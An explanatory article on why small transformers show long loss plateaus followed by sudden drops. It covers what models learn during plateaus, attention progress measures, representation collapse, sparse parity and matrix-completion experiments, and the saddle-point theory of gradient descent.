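# Loss plateaus and sudden drops in small transformers, and what they show about when circuits form

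## Small transformers, loss curves and circuits

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols (tokens) and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. Researchers also train very small transformers, with one or two layers, on artificial tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error. On many artificial tasks, the loss stays almost flat for a long time, above the lowest value it could reach, and then falls steeply within a short stretch of steps. The flat part is a *loss plateau* and the steep part is a *sudden drop*, which researchers also call a phase change, a phase transition or abrupt learning.

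Small transformers are convenient to study because researchers can stop training at any step and look for a *circuit*, the set of parts that performs a particular task. Whether a sudden drop in the loss marks the moment a circuit forms matters for large models too. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a capability can appear after a little extra training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

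### Next-token prediction and the loss

The model reads a sequence from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is zero when *p* = 1. The training loss is the average of these losses over positions and over many sequences. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

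The height of a loss plateau can show what a model has already learned. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give an example in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Each of their sequences contained two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two, and the model had to predict the third image's label. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random from sequence to sequence. Giving all five labels equal probability would produce a loss of ln 5 = 1.61 nats and an accuracy of 20%. During the plateau, the loss was ln 2 = 0.69 nats and accuracy was about 50%, because the model placed roughly equal probability on the two labels in the sequence. It had learned to rule out the other three labels but not to choose between those two.

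A loss also has a floor, which is often above zero. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained transformers on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, where each output bit is the parity (the sum modulo 2) of three particular input bits. The output is fully predictable from the input, but no model can predict the input itself because it is random. For a sequence of *T* states with *S* cells each and *C* possible values per cell, they give the minimum loss as (*S* − 1)/(*ST*) · ln *C*, with the −1 because the model never has to predict the first token. With *S* = 16, *T* = 2 and *C* = 2, this is 15/32 × 0.69, or about 0.32 nats. A model whose loss is flat at 0.6 is therefore on a plateau, while one at 0.32 has finished learning. Telling these cases apart from the curve's shape alone is impossible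 without knowing the floor, and nobody knows the floor for ordinary text.

### The parts of a one- or two-layer transformer

Much later work on circuits relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An *embedding* turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, usually with a second vector added to mark its position. Each position then has one running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written. At the end, an *unembedding* turns the vector at each position into scores for the next token, which are then converted into probabilities.

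A layer normally has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention heads. The MLP is a small two-stage network that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices and works as follows.

1. The query weights turn the vector at the current position into a query, and the key weights turn the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key.
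2. The head multiplies the query with every key. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights, for all positions together, make up the *attention map*.
3. The value weights turn each position's vector into a value, and the head takes the average of these values according to the attention map.
4. The output weights write that average into the residual stream at the current position.

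The query and key weights therefore determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head can attend to the right position and copy nothing useful, or have useful value and output weights while its attention is still spread evenly over the sequence. Either way, the prediction improves little, so half of a mechanism could in principle exist while the loss is flat.

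The number of layers limits what a transformer can compute. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, because no information moves between positions. One layer of attention lets it combine the current token with earlier tokens. With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first. The induction circuit is an example. It is a pair of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

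In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a model with one layer and one head on a task they call the moving-window sum. The input is a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output repeats the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17. An input that begins 3, 5, 16 has outputs that begin 3, 8, 4. To produce the third output, the attention head has to fetch the 5 and the 16, and the later weights have to turn that pair into a 4. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax in their main experiments to rule it out as a cause of slow learning, since earlier work had attributed slow learning to it. They report similar results with softmax included.

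### Circuits and the evidence for them

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation in which some components, and the connections that carry information between them, jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. In a small transformer, the components are mostly attention heads and MLPs. In the moving-window sum, the circuit is the head that fetches two neighbours and the weights that add them.

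Attention maps are the easiest evidence to collect. Gopalani and Hu found that after the drop, the map was sparse and each output position attended to exactly the inputs it needs. They could see no such pattern before the drop. This is suggestive, but an attention map shows only where a head attends. The model's answer may not depend on the information the head retrieves.

*Ablation* tests that dependence. The researcher switches a component off, for example by setting its output to zero, and measures how much performance drops. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary. If the behaviour survives, the component may still contribute to it, because other components may be able to do the same job. Singh and colleagues found such redundancy among the eight heads in the second layer of their model. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, except for the strongest, whose removal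 lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yet with every other second-layer head switched off, the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven together also reached about 98% without it.

In *patching*, the researcher replaces a component's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) with activations from another run and measures the change in the output. The other run usually processes a different input, but it can also come from the same model at a different stage of training, which makes patching directly useful for studying when circuits form. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies of the weights (checkpoints) from throughout training. They found the first checkpoint at which a model solved a given prompt and inserted attention maps from it into the checkpoint just before. With the maps of 16 heads in place,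 the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of its weights could evidently use those maps already. The result shows that the maps were enough, but it is weaker evidence of how many the model needed, because the researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt.

Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it runs on activations from a corrupted input. They add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Ablating a circuit in the finished model shows that it matters at the end of training, but not when it formed or whether its formation caused the improvement. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the measurement at many checkpoints or intervene during training. Singh and colleagues intervened by *clamping*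 chosen activations, which means holding them at fixed values throughout training, and observed how the rest of the model learned.

### Why researchers use algorithmic tasks

When a formula defines the task, the experimenter can calculate the loss floor and knows the correct attention map. In the moving-window sum, the definition determines which inputs each output needs, so Gopalani and Hu could measure progress as the share of all attention weight that falls on those pairs of positions. In the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, the table that generates the data is also the correct map, with one row per output bit and three marked entries in each row. A *progress measure* is a number, like this share of attention weight, that a researcher can compute from the inside of a model and that may change while the loss is still flat.

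Natural language offers no such reference. Baherwani and colleagues note that next-token prediction on text has no single true attention pattern, so they used synthetic data to study what makes patterns hard to learn. This makes the setting artificial, and the task still determines only what the model as a whole must attend to, not which head does so. In one drop they examined closely, two heads jointly learned a single row of the table, so a measure that followed either head alone could miss part of the circuit.

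### Training data and the shape of the curve

In *online training*, the model gets fresh samples at every step. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new lists at each step from 16¹⁶ possible lists (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), so in practice their model never saw the same list twice. With no repeated examples to memorise, its losses on training data and unseen data followed practically the same curve. In training on a *fixed dataset*, the model sees the same examples repeatedly. It can memorise them, so its training loss can fall below its loss on unseen data.

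The experiment by Singh and colleagues lies in between. They used 50 image classes and held back 4 of the 20 ordered label pairs for testing. With 50 × 49 ordered pairs of images, 2 choices for the final image and the 16 remaining label pairs, there were 78,400 distinct training sequences, few enough for sequences to repeat during training. Yet after the drop the model also handled image classes and label pairs it had never seen, so memorising does not explain its success.

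The simplest loss curve has one plateau and one drop. The moving-window sum and the image-labelling task both produce it. In the image-labelling task, the loss falls from ln 2 to nearly zero and accuracy rises to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues suggest that their plateau may indicate a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows the same kind of curve and calls the flat stretch after the drop a second, final plateau. If the loss can fall no further after the drop, only the first plateau needs explaining.

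Other curves look like a staircase. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on the parity task and saw several plateaus and drops within one run. They plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that the model learned one row of the table at each drop. Learning a row of parity is all-or-nothing, because a model that has only two of the three relevant bits still has even odds of getting the answer right. Each newly learned row cuts the loss on one output bit from ln 2 to zero, which lowers the average loss over 32 tokens by only 0.02 nats. The order of the rows and the timing of the drops changed with the random seed used to set the initial weights. Plateau-like curves are common in other neural network training too, according to *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), and models that learn to predict a token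 from several preceding tokens pass through stages in which they use fewer of them.

The last shape requires a fixed dataset and separate curves for training and test loss. The training loss falls early, while the test loss stays high for a long time before dropping. This is *grokking*, in which a model generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training set. Gopalani and Hu distinguish it from the drops they study because online training has no fixed training set to memorise. During the delay in grokking, the model already does well on its training data, whereas a model on an online plateau is still failing at part of the task by every measure of loss.

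### What the drop could mark

The drop might be the moment a circuit forms. If so, the attention map should look unstructured until just before the loss falls, and then change within the same few steps. The drop might instead be the end of a long formation, in which case a progress measure would climb throughout the plateau. Or the circuit might be largely in place earlier but only start to reduce the loss at the drop, because a later layer could not yet use the heads' output or because a memorised solution still dominated the model's output.

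Early evidence is mixed on whether circuits form suddenly. In the moving-window sum, the share of attention on the correct positions rose notably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and later reached nearly 0.8. This is evidence against a circuit that appears all at once. In the parity task, the two heads behind one drop had nearly uniform attention at step 2,500 and attended to the correct row at step 3,000, and the loss fell in between, which looks much more like a single event. But two snapshots 500 steps apart cannot show whether the attention or the loss changed first, and an attention map averaged over many sequences may look uniform even after attention has begun to favour some positions. Barez and colleagues warn that changes in behaviour and changes inside a model need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. Their order and the gap between them have to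 be measured for each task.

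## What the model has learned while the loss is flat

During a plateau, a small transformer usually gets the easy part of its task right and fails at the rest. The moving-window sum is a convenient example because a short calculation gives the loss a model should have if it gets only the easy part right.

### The moving-window sum

Gopalani and Hu write each example as one sequence of 33 tokens: the 16 inputs, a separator, and the 16 outputs. Their model's single head uses *linear* attention, which has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. They train the model on fresh sequences with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They compute the training loss over the whole sequence, including the inputs, but measure accuracy only on the 16 outputs.

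The model soon gets the first output right, since it is a copy of the first input, but does poorly on the other 15. Of the 256 possible pairs of neighbours, 16 add up to 0 modulo 17, and 15 add up to each of the other 16 results. A model that has learned only these overall frequencies has an average loss of 2.83 nats on each sum, almost the same as for 17 equally likely answers (ln 17). With zero loss on the first output, the average over all 16 outputs is 15/16 × 2.83 = 2.66 nats, compared with 0 for a model that has solved the task.

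The training loss has different levels because it includes the random inputs. Each sequence has 32 tokens to predict:

- 15 inputs, at ln 16 = 2.77 nats each, which no amount of training can reduce
- the separator, which always comes in the same place and costs nothing
- the first output, which also costs nothing once the model copies it
- 15 sums, at 2.83 nats each on the plateau and 0 when solved

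The training loss should therefore be about 2.63 nats on the plateau and 1.30 after the drop. Gopalani and Hu plot this loss but don't state the plateau's height in their text, so these values can only be compared with their curve. A plateau clearly below 2.63 would mean the model already had some information about individual sums.

### Partial solutions in other tasks

Gopalani and Hu trained similar models on several other tasks and describe what each one does on its plateau.

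| Task | Correct output | Output on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | A copy of the first input, then sums of neighbours | First output correct |
| Prefix sum | The running total of the inputs, modulo 17 | First output correct |
| Permutation | The 16 inputs, rearranged in an order that the sequence specifies | The right tokens in the wrong order |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers with up to four digits each | Leading digit correct (0 or 1) |
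| Histogram | For each input, the number of times it occurs in the list | Almost entirely one repeated token |

In the addition task, the leading digit only records whether the sum reaches 10,000, so the model is choosing between two options. In the permutation task, the model has narrowed down the candidates by outputting only tokens from the list. A list of 16 random draws from 16 values contains about 10 different values on average, so this rules out about 6. The image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues had similarly narrowed five labels down to two.

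It is hard to call the histogram output a partial solution, because repeating one token solves no identifiable part of the task. It may still be a sensible guess. The inputs are 16 random draws from 12 values, so a given input most often occurs exactly twice in the list, and a model that always output 2 would be right about 37% of the time. Gopalani and Hu also tested reversing and copying a list, but the plateau on those tasks was so short that they name no partial solution.

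### Repeated tokens and near-parallel hidden states

The wrong answers on the plateau follow a pattern too. Gopalani and Hu define the *repetition frequency* as the share of output tokens that equal the next one:

ρ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁], for i from 1 to n − 1

In the moving-window sum, ρ is small in the untrained model and climbs to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps. The correct outputs repeat far less. Two neighbouring sums share one input, so they are equal only if the input each adds to it is the same, which happens once in 16 cases. The first two outputs are never equal, so the correct value of ρ is about 0.06.

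A loss of 2.83 nats per sum implies that the model gives nearly equal probabilities to all 17 answers. Its outputs can still repeat one token frequently because Gopalani and Hu generate them by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. If the model were confident in the repeated token, its loss would be much higher, since that token is usually wrong.

The same pattern appears in the model's *hidden states*, the vectors it turns into scores for the next token at each position. Gopalani and Hu compared hidden states at different output positions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Early in training, the average similarity rose to about 0.95, excluding the first output, which the model already predicts correctly. They call this *representation collapse*. Because the final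 layer applies the same function at every position, nearly parallel hidden states produce similar scores and often the same token.

The collapse happens in the attention layer. The vectors at different positions are not nearly parallel when they enter the layer, but when they leave it, their similarity approaches 1 and they are much longer. The head probably adds almost the same large vector at every output position because it has not yet learned to attend to different inputs for different outputs.

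Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the collapse with softmax attention, several heads, up to six layers and plain stochastic gradient descent, so neither depends on linear attention or Adam. They report similar signs early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. In the deeper models, the collapse was milder in the early layers and strongest in the last.

The model may repeat tokens because it picks up the few repetitions in its training data and exaggerates them. The prefix-sum task tests this because its neighbouring outputs differ by an input between 1 and 16, so they are never equal. The model trained on this task did not repeat tokens back to back, but its outputs still consisted of a few recurring tokens, and the average similarity between hidden states rose to 0.8. Gopalani and Hu measured this looser repetition using the entropy of the tokens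 within one output sequence, Σ p ln(1/p), where p is a token's share of the sequence. This entropy fell far below that of the correct outputs. The data thus affect the form of the repetition, but the model produces too little variety even when the data contain no consecutive repeats.

In a second control task, the correct output is the first input repeated 16 times. The loss fell without a noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the average similarity to about 0.5. Early in training, more than 90% of the output tokens matched the first output token, even when that token was wrong. Accuracy therefore stayed flat for a short while as the loss fell. Results were similar when the repeated number went up by one halfway through the output, or after every four positions.

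These controls suggest that repetition appears first because it is easy for a transformer to learn. They do not explain why a model trained on sums goes through a repetition stage at all, and Gopalani and Hu leave that question open.

### Progress in the attention map

Gopalani and Hu compute the share of attention on the correct positions as follows:

APM = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the correct pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

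APM stands for *attention progress measure*, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j when it computes the output at position i. The measure uses absolute values because linear attention can produce negative weights. Each correct pair links an output to an input it depends on. The first output depends on one input and each of the others depends on two, so there are 31 correct pairs. If the head spread its attention evenly, the measure would be below 0.08.

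Between steps 50 and 150, this measure rose, and the repetition frequency and the similarity between hidden states began to fall. The model's outputs and attention were therefore both changing while the loss was still nearly flat.

In this task, attention can get much better before the loss falls noticeably. Suppose the head has learned to fetch one of the two neighbours but not the other. The missing input is never 0, so knowing one input rules out only one of the 17 possible sums. This lowers the loss on that output from 2.83 to 2.77 nats, and the overall training loss by only 0.03. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having both inputs and adding them correctly.

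### Sparse parities and the origin of the idea

The idea of tracking hidden progress comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They studied the *sparse parity* problem. Each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. As in the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, predictions based on only some of the relevant bits are no better than guessing, so in a search that tries one set of bits after another, a nearly correct set does no better than any other wrong set.

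Barak and colleagues trained MLPs, single neurons and, with less reliable results, transformers. In almost all of them, the loss had a long plateau followed by a rapid fall. Three results suggest that training was not just searching at random for the right bits during the plateau. A random search should sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no run did in a million trials. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times, even though they saw different data. If each neuron searched at random independently, very wide networks should have been proportionally faster, but they were not.

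They attribute this to the gradient, which contains a weak signal about the right bits from the first step. They illustrate it with a calculation for a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron outputs the weighted sum of the bits if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.

1. Apart from its sign, the average gradient on weight i measures how strongly the product of the label and bit i correlates with whether the +1s are in the majority.
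2. If bit i is relevant, it appears in the label already. Multiplying by it again cancels it, because (±1)² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits.
3. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying by it leaves a product of k + 1 bits.
4. When k is small compared with n, the majority correlates more strongly with the shorter product. The relevant weights therefore get the larger gradients.

With five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient is 0.19 in size for each of the two relevant weights and 0.06 for each of the other three. These values are correlations known as Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call the difference between them a *Fourier gap*. For this neuron, with n bits of which k are relevant, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k − 1)/2). With longer strings or more relevant bits, random variation between batches hides the gap, and training has to accumulate many small updates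 before the relevant weights stand out.

Measurements during training fit this account. In a network with one sine-wave neuron, the gap was positive from the start and tended to grow. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it clearly exceeded random drift while the loss was still flat. The loss improved visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. For a simplified network, they proved that when at least three bits matter, the share of training time spent with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the input gets longer.

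Most of this evidence comes from networks without attention, and the proofs cover only special cases. Still, it shows that steady growth in a few weights can produce a plateau followed by a drop.

### Matrix completion

Unlike the sparse parity problem, filling in missing entries of a matrix has a partial solution. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT on this task and directly tested what the model was doing during its plateau. BERT is a type of transformer that can use tokens both before and after a position.

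The matrices have low rank, so every row is a combination of the same few rows, and the known entries can determine the missing ones. In a small example from Gopalani and colleagues, the rows are (1, ?, 3), (1, −2, ?) and (−2, 4, ?). All three are multiples of (1, −2, 3), so the missing numbers are −2, 3 and −6. On the plateau, the model would copy the known numbers and put 0 in the gaps.

The main experiment used 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2, and each entry had a 30% chance of being hidden. The model had four layers with eight heads each, and it trained on 256 new matrices at every step. The loss was the mean squared error over all entries, and it dropped suddenly at around step 15,000.

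The height of this plateau can also be calculated. Each entry is the sum of two products of random numbers between −1 and 1, so it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/9. A model that always answers 0 should therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.222 on the hidden entries. Gopalani and colleagues measured 0.2236 at step 4,000.

They then checked that the model was copying. When they replaced the marker for a missing entry with the token for 0.44, the model's output there was close to 0.44. The model also copied matrices of random numbers that had no low-rank structure. This copying needs no attention, because each answer comes out at the same position as its input. During the plateau, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly left the error on hidden entries at 0.2236. In the finished model, the same intervention raised that error from 0.013 to 0.218, almost back to its plateau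 level.

The model had already learned some of what it needed later before the drop. The token embeddings, which represent the numbers, were already arranged by sign and size. The positional embeddings, which tell the model where an entry sits in the matrix, were not grouped by column until step 20,000 or later. Gopalani and colleagues point out that the early arrangement of the token embeddings is expected, since the model has to represent numbers properly even to copy them.

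They also transplanted the finished model's query, key and value weights into the model from step 4,000. The error on hidden entries stayed at 0.2246, probably because those weights rely on positional embeddings that had not formed yet. In another experiment, they retrained one type of component at a time while holding the others at their final values. The token embeddings and the MLPs learned without a plateau. The positional embeddings had the longest plateau, and the loss dropped just before step 40,000, much later than in normal training.

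Which part of the task is easy depends on the architecture. Gopalani and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style model, which reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the complete one token by token. Its loss also dropped suddenly, but this was when it learned to copy the known entries. Copying requires attention in this model because it has to find the matching position earlier in the sequence. The model never filled in the missing entries as well as BERT did.

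### Intermediate results inside the model

Structure in the weights does not prove that the model computes anything useful with them during the plateau. Naidu, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results in the residual stream (*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, 2025). They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. For several of these, they trained *linear probes*, simple models that try to read a chosen quantity from the residual stream, such as the carry bit in binary addition.

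While the loss was still flat or falling slowly, the probes could decode some of these quantities better than probes trained on a model with random weights. Naidu and colleagues call such quantities *quiet features*. In addition and multiplication, they appeared first at the early positions of the answer. To test whether the carry mattered, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the residual stream. In 16-bit addition, this raised the loss from less than 10⁻⁹ to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

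However, the test was run on a model with a loss below 10⁻⁹, which had already solved the task. It shows that the finished model needs the carry, but not that the carry present on the plateau led to the drop. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, possibly because the model had switched to a different representation. Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this further.

### Whether progress is visible only in hindsight

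Most of these measures require knowing the solution. The attention progress measure requires a list of correct positions, the Fourier gap requires the relevant bits, and a probe for the carry is based on the assumption that the model adds by carrying. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure is of little use for monitoring a model whose solution is still unknown. Researchers also risk cherry-picking, because many quantities differ between an untrained and a finished model, and some will happen to change early.

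Progress measures can be trivial. Barak and colleagues define one as any function of the state of training that helps to predict how much time is left. In their example, a program tries every set of bits in a fixed order. The attempt number is a progress measure, but the program learns nothing about the right bits until it reaches them. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing measures in work on grokking identify properties that change as a model starts to generalise, but don't prove that those properties are necessary.

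Cherry-picking is not much of a worry for the moving-window sum, because the task's definition fixes the correct positions before training starts. The prefix-sum task is less clear-cut, because the researchers had to look at the finished model to know which attention map to measure progress against. The trained model attends to the previous output and one new input. This is a shorter route to the same total than attending to all the inputs so far, which the task's definition might suggest.

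Some measures of progress can be computed without knowing the solution. These include Barak and colleagues' largest weight change, the repetition frequency and the similarity between hidden states. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of grokking, reports general-purpose metrics that reveal hidden progress on sparse parities, modular addition and a related algebraic task without any analysis of the task itself. It acknowledges that these metrics are harder to interpret. A fall in similarity between hidden states, for example, is a sign that the model is changing but does not identify the circuit that is forming.

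Predicting the time of the drop is harder still. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 and built their measures from that analysis. The measures changed fairly smoothly before the model generalised, but the researchers had no threshold for predicting when this would happen. An early rise in a measure also doesn't prove that the rise causes the drop. Gopalani and Hu tested causation for attention by changing the strength of the correct attention weights during training. The plateau shortened when they strengthened these weights and lengthened when they weakened them.

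## How gradient descent produces a flat stretch and then a drop

Weights change during a plateau, but very slowly at first. One explanation is that many of a transformer's weights affect the output only when multiplied by other weights. In an attention head, the query weights multiply the key weights, and the value weights multiply the output weights. If both factors of a product are close to zero, changing one of them hardly affects the output, so its gradient is tiny and it hardly changes.

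### Two weights that multiply each other

The smallest model with this property has two weights, a and b, whose product should equal 1. Its loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion called *gradient flow*, which most of the theory in this area assumes. The two weights then change at these rates:

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product s = ab obeys

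ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

While s is small, 1 − s is close to 1, so s grows exponentially and doubles every 0.35 time units. From s = 0.0001, it takes about 3.5 units to reach 10% of the target and only 2.2 more to reach 90%. Over the first 2.3 units, s grows a hundredfold, but the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. From s = 0.00000001, reaching 10% takes about 8.1 units, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without changing the steepness of the drop.

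A model with a single weight s and loss ½(1 − s)² has no plateau. Gradient descent gives ds/dt = 1 − s, so learning is fastest at the start, and s reaches 10% of the target after about 0.1 units of time.

### Saddle points

At a = b = 0, both rates of change are zero, although the loss is still ½. Increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it, so this is a saddle point. A model that starts exactly there stays there, but if it starts nearby, its distance from the saddle point usually grows exponentially, so it moves slowly at first.

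The plateau requires both weights to be small. With a = 1 and b = 0, the product is still zero and the loss ½, but b starts growing immediately. Two models can therefore have the same loss even though one is stuck near a saddle point and the other is about to learn quickly.

The equations come from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no other operation in between. Saxe and colleagues split the training data into separate input-output patterns, each with its own strength. Each pattern behaves like the pair a and b, except that the product has to reach the pattern's strength instead of 1. The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength.

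When patterns differ in strength, the loss falls in steps. Suppose the product of one pair of weights has to reach 1 and the product of another pair has to reach 0.5, and both products start at 0.00000001. The stronger pattern rises from 10% to 90% of its target between 8.1 and 10.3 time units. The weaker one doesn't reach 10% of its target until 15.5. In between, the loss stays close to 0.125, the level for a model that has learned only the stronger pattern. This plateau is near another saddle point, where the first product has reached its target and the second is still almost zero. Researchers call this movement from one saddle point to the next *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

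The exact solution of Saxe and colleagues holds only when the inputs are uncorrelated, the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with each other, and the two factors start out equal. In simulations, the formula also approximated reasonably well the behavior of linear networks with small random weights and of one nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

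### From linear networks to transformers

Ordinary random starting weights do not always put a network near a saddle point. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens as deep linear networks get wider. If the variance of the starting weights shrinks more slowly than 1/width, training starts close to a solution and far from any saddle point, and the loss typically falls exponentially with no plateau. If it shrinks faster, training starts close to a saddle point.

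In one experiment by Jacot and colleagues, a network with four weight matrices had to fit a matrix of rank 3. The loss had three plateaus, and the rank of the network's overall matrix increased from each plateau to the next. They proved only that, under gradient flow with vanishingly small starting weights, the network moves from the saddle point at zero to the next saddle point. The rest of the sequence is a conjecture supported by simulations.

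Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, extended the argument to transformers. They simplified each attention head by making its four weight matrices diagonal, so that all entries off the diagonal are zero. The head's output then depends only on products of two numbers, either a query entry times a key entry or a value entry times an output entry. If all weights start at about size α, training proceeds in stages:

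1. Each product grows exponentially at its own rate, while the loss stays flat for a time proportional to ln(1/α).
2. The product that first reaches a noticeable size grows to its full value. This takes a time that does not depend on α, and the loss drops.
3. The model settles near a new saddle point, and the remaining products continue to grow from wherever they are.

At most one product becomes noticeable per stage. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries, so the rank of one head's combined query-key or value-output matrix rises by at most one per stage, a pattern called *gradual rank increase*.

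The proof covers only the training of the attention weights. It requires diagonal weights, tiny starting values, gradient flow and smooth activation functions. It also requires the weights to settle at finite values, which they may not do under cross-entropy loss if the model can get every answer right. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) points out that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear networks, although experiments with ReLU networks had already shown several plateaus.

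Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary vision transformers and the language model GPT-2 with Adam, without the simplifications. They subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and tracked a smoothed version of the rank of the difference. This rank rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with the rank of the starting weights. The effect was clearer with smaller starting weights but also appeared at the default size. This supports the idea that learning adds a few directions at a time. It is weaker evidence for separate plateaus, since average rank can rise smoothly without the loss falling in steps.

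### One drop or several in linear attention

Training with full weight matrices can be analyzed mathematically if the attention has no softmax. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one layer of this linear attention on regression problems. Each sequence contains N example pairs (x, y) with y = w · x, followed by a new input x_q whose y the model must predict. The vector w changes at random from sequence to sequence, so the model must infer it from the examples.

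They compared two ways of setting up the weights. In the *merged* version, each head has a single matrix U in place of separate query and key weights. The prediction is a sum over heads:

ŷ = Σ v βᵀU x_q

Here v is the head's value weight, a single number, and β is the average of y times x over the examples. The trainable part is a product of two factors, v and U, as in the two-weight model. The gradient vanishes only where v and U are zero in every head or where the model has reached the lowest possible loss. Once a value weight has grown, every entry of U in that head receives a usable gradient, so the model doesn't get stuck at an intermediate solution. The loss has one plateau and one drop, and the plateau's length grows with ln(1/starting size).

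In the *separate* version, each head has a key vector k and a query vector q, and the matrix kqᵀ takes the place of U. This matrix has rank 1, so a head can handle only one direction of the input at a time. The inputs vary along D independent directions, the principal components, each with its own variance λ. Training can stall at any of 2ᴰ functions, one for each subset of these directions. From small starting weights, the model visits only D + 1 of these functions, learning the directions in order of decreasing variance.

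One experiment used four directions, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 examples per sequence. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the losses below, and the plateaus in their simulations matched these values well.

| Directions learned | Loss with very long sequences | Loss with 31 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
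| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

With very long sequences, the loss on each plateau is the total variance of the directions that the model has not learned. With 31 examples, some error remains even at the end, although the examples determine w exactly. This is because the trained model applies the same matrix to every sequence, while the spread of the inputs varies slightly between sequences.

On each plateau, the model has a working partial solution. After two drops, for example, it predicts y from the two directions with the most variance and ignores the other two. Statisticians call this principal component regression. Each drop in this model occurs when the key and query vectors of one head grow and align with the next direction, while the other heads hardly change.

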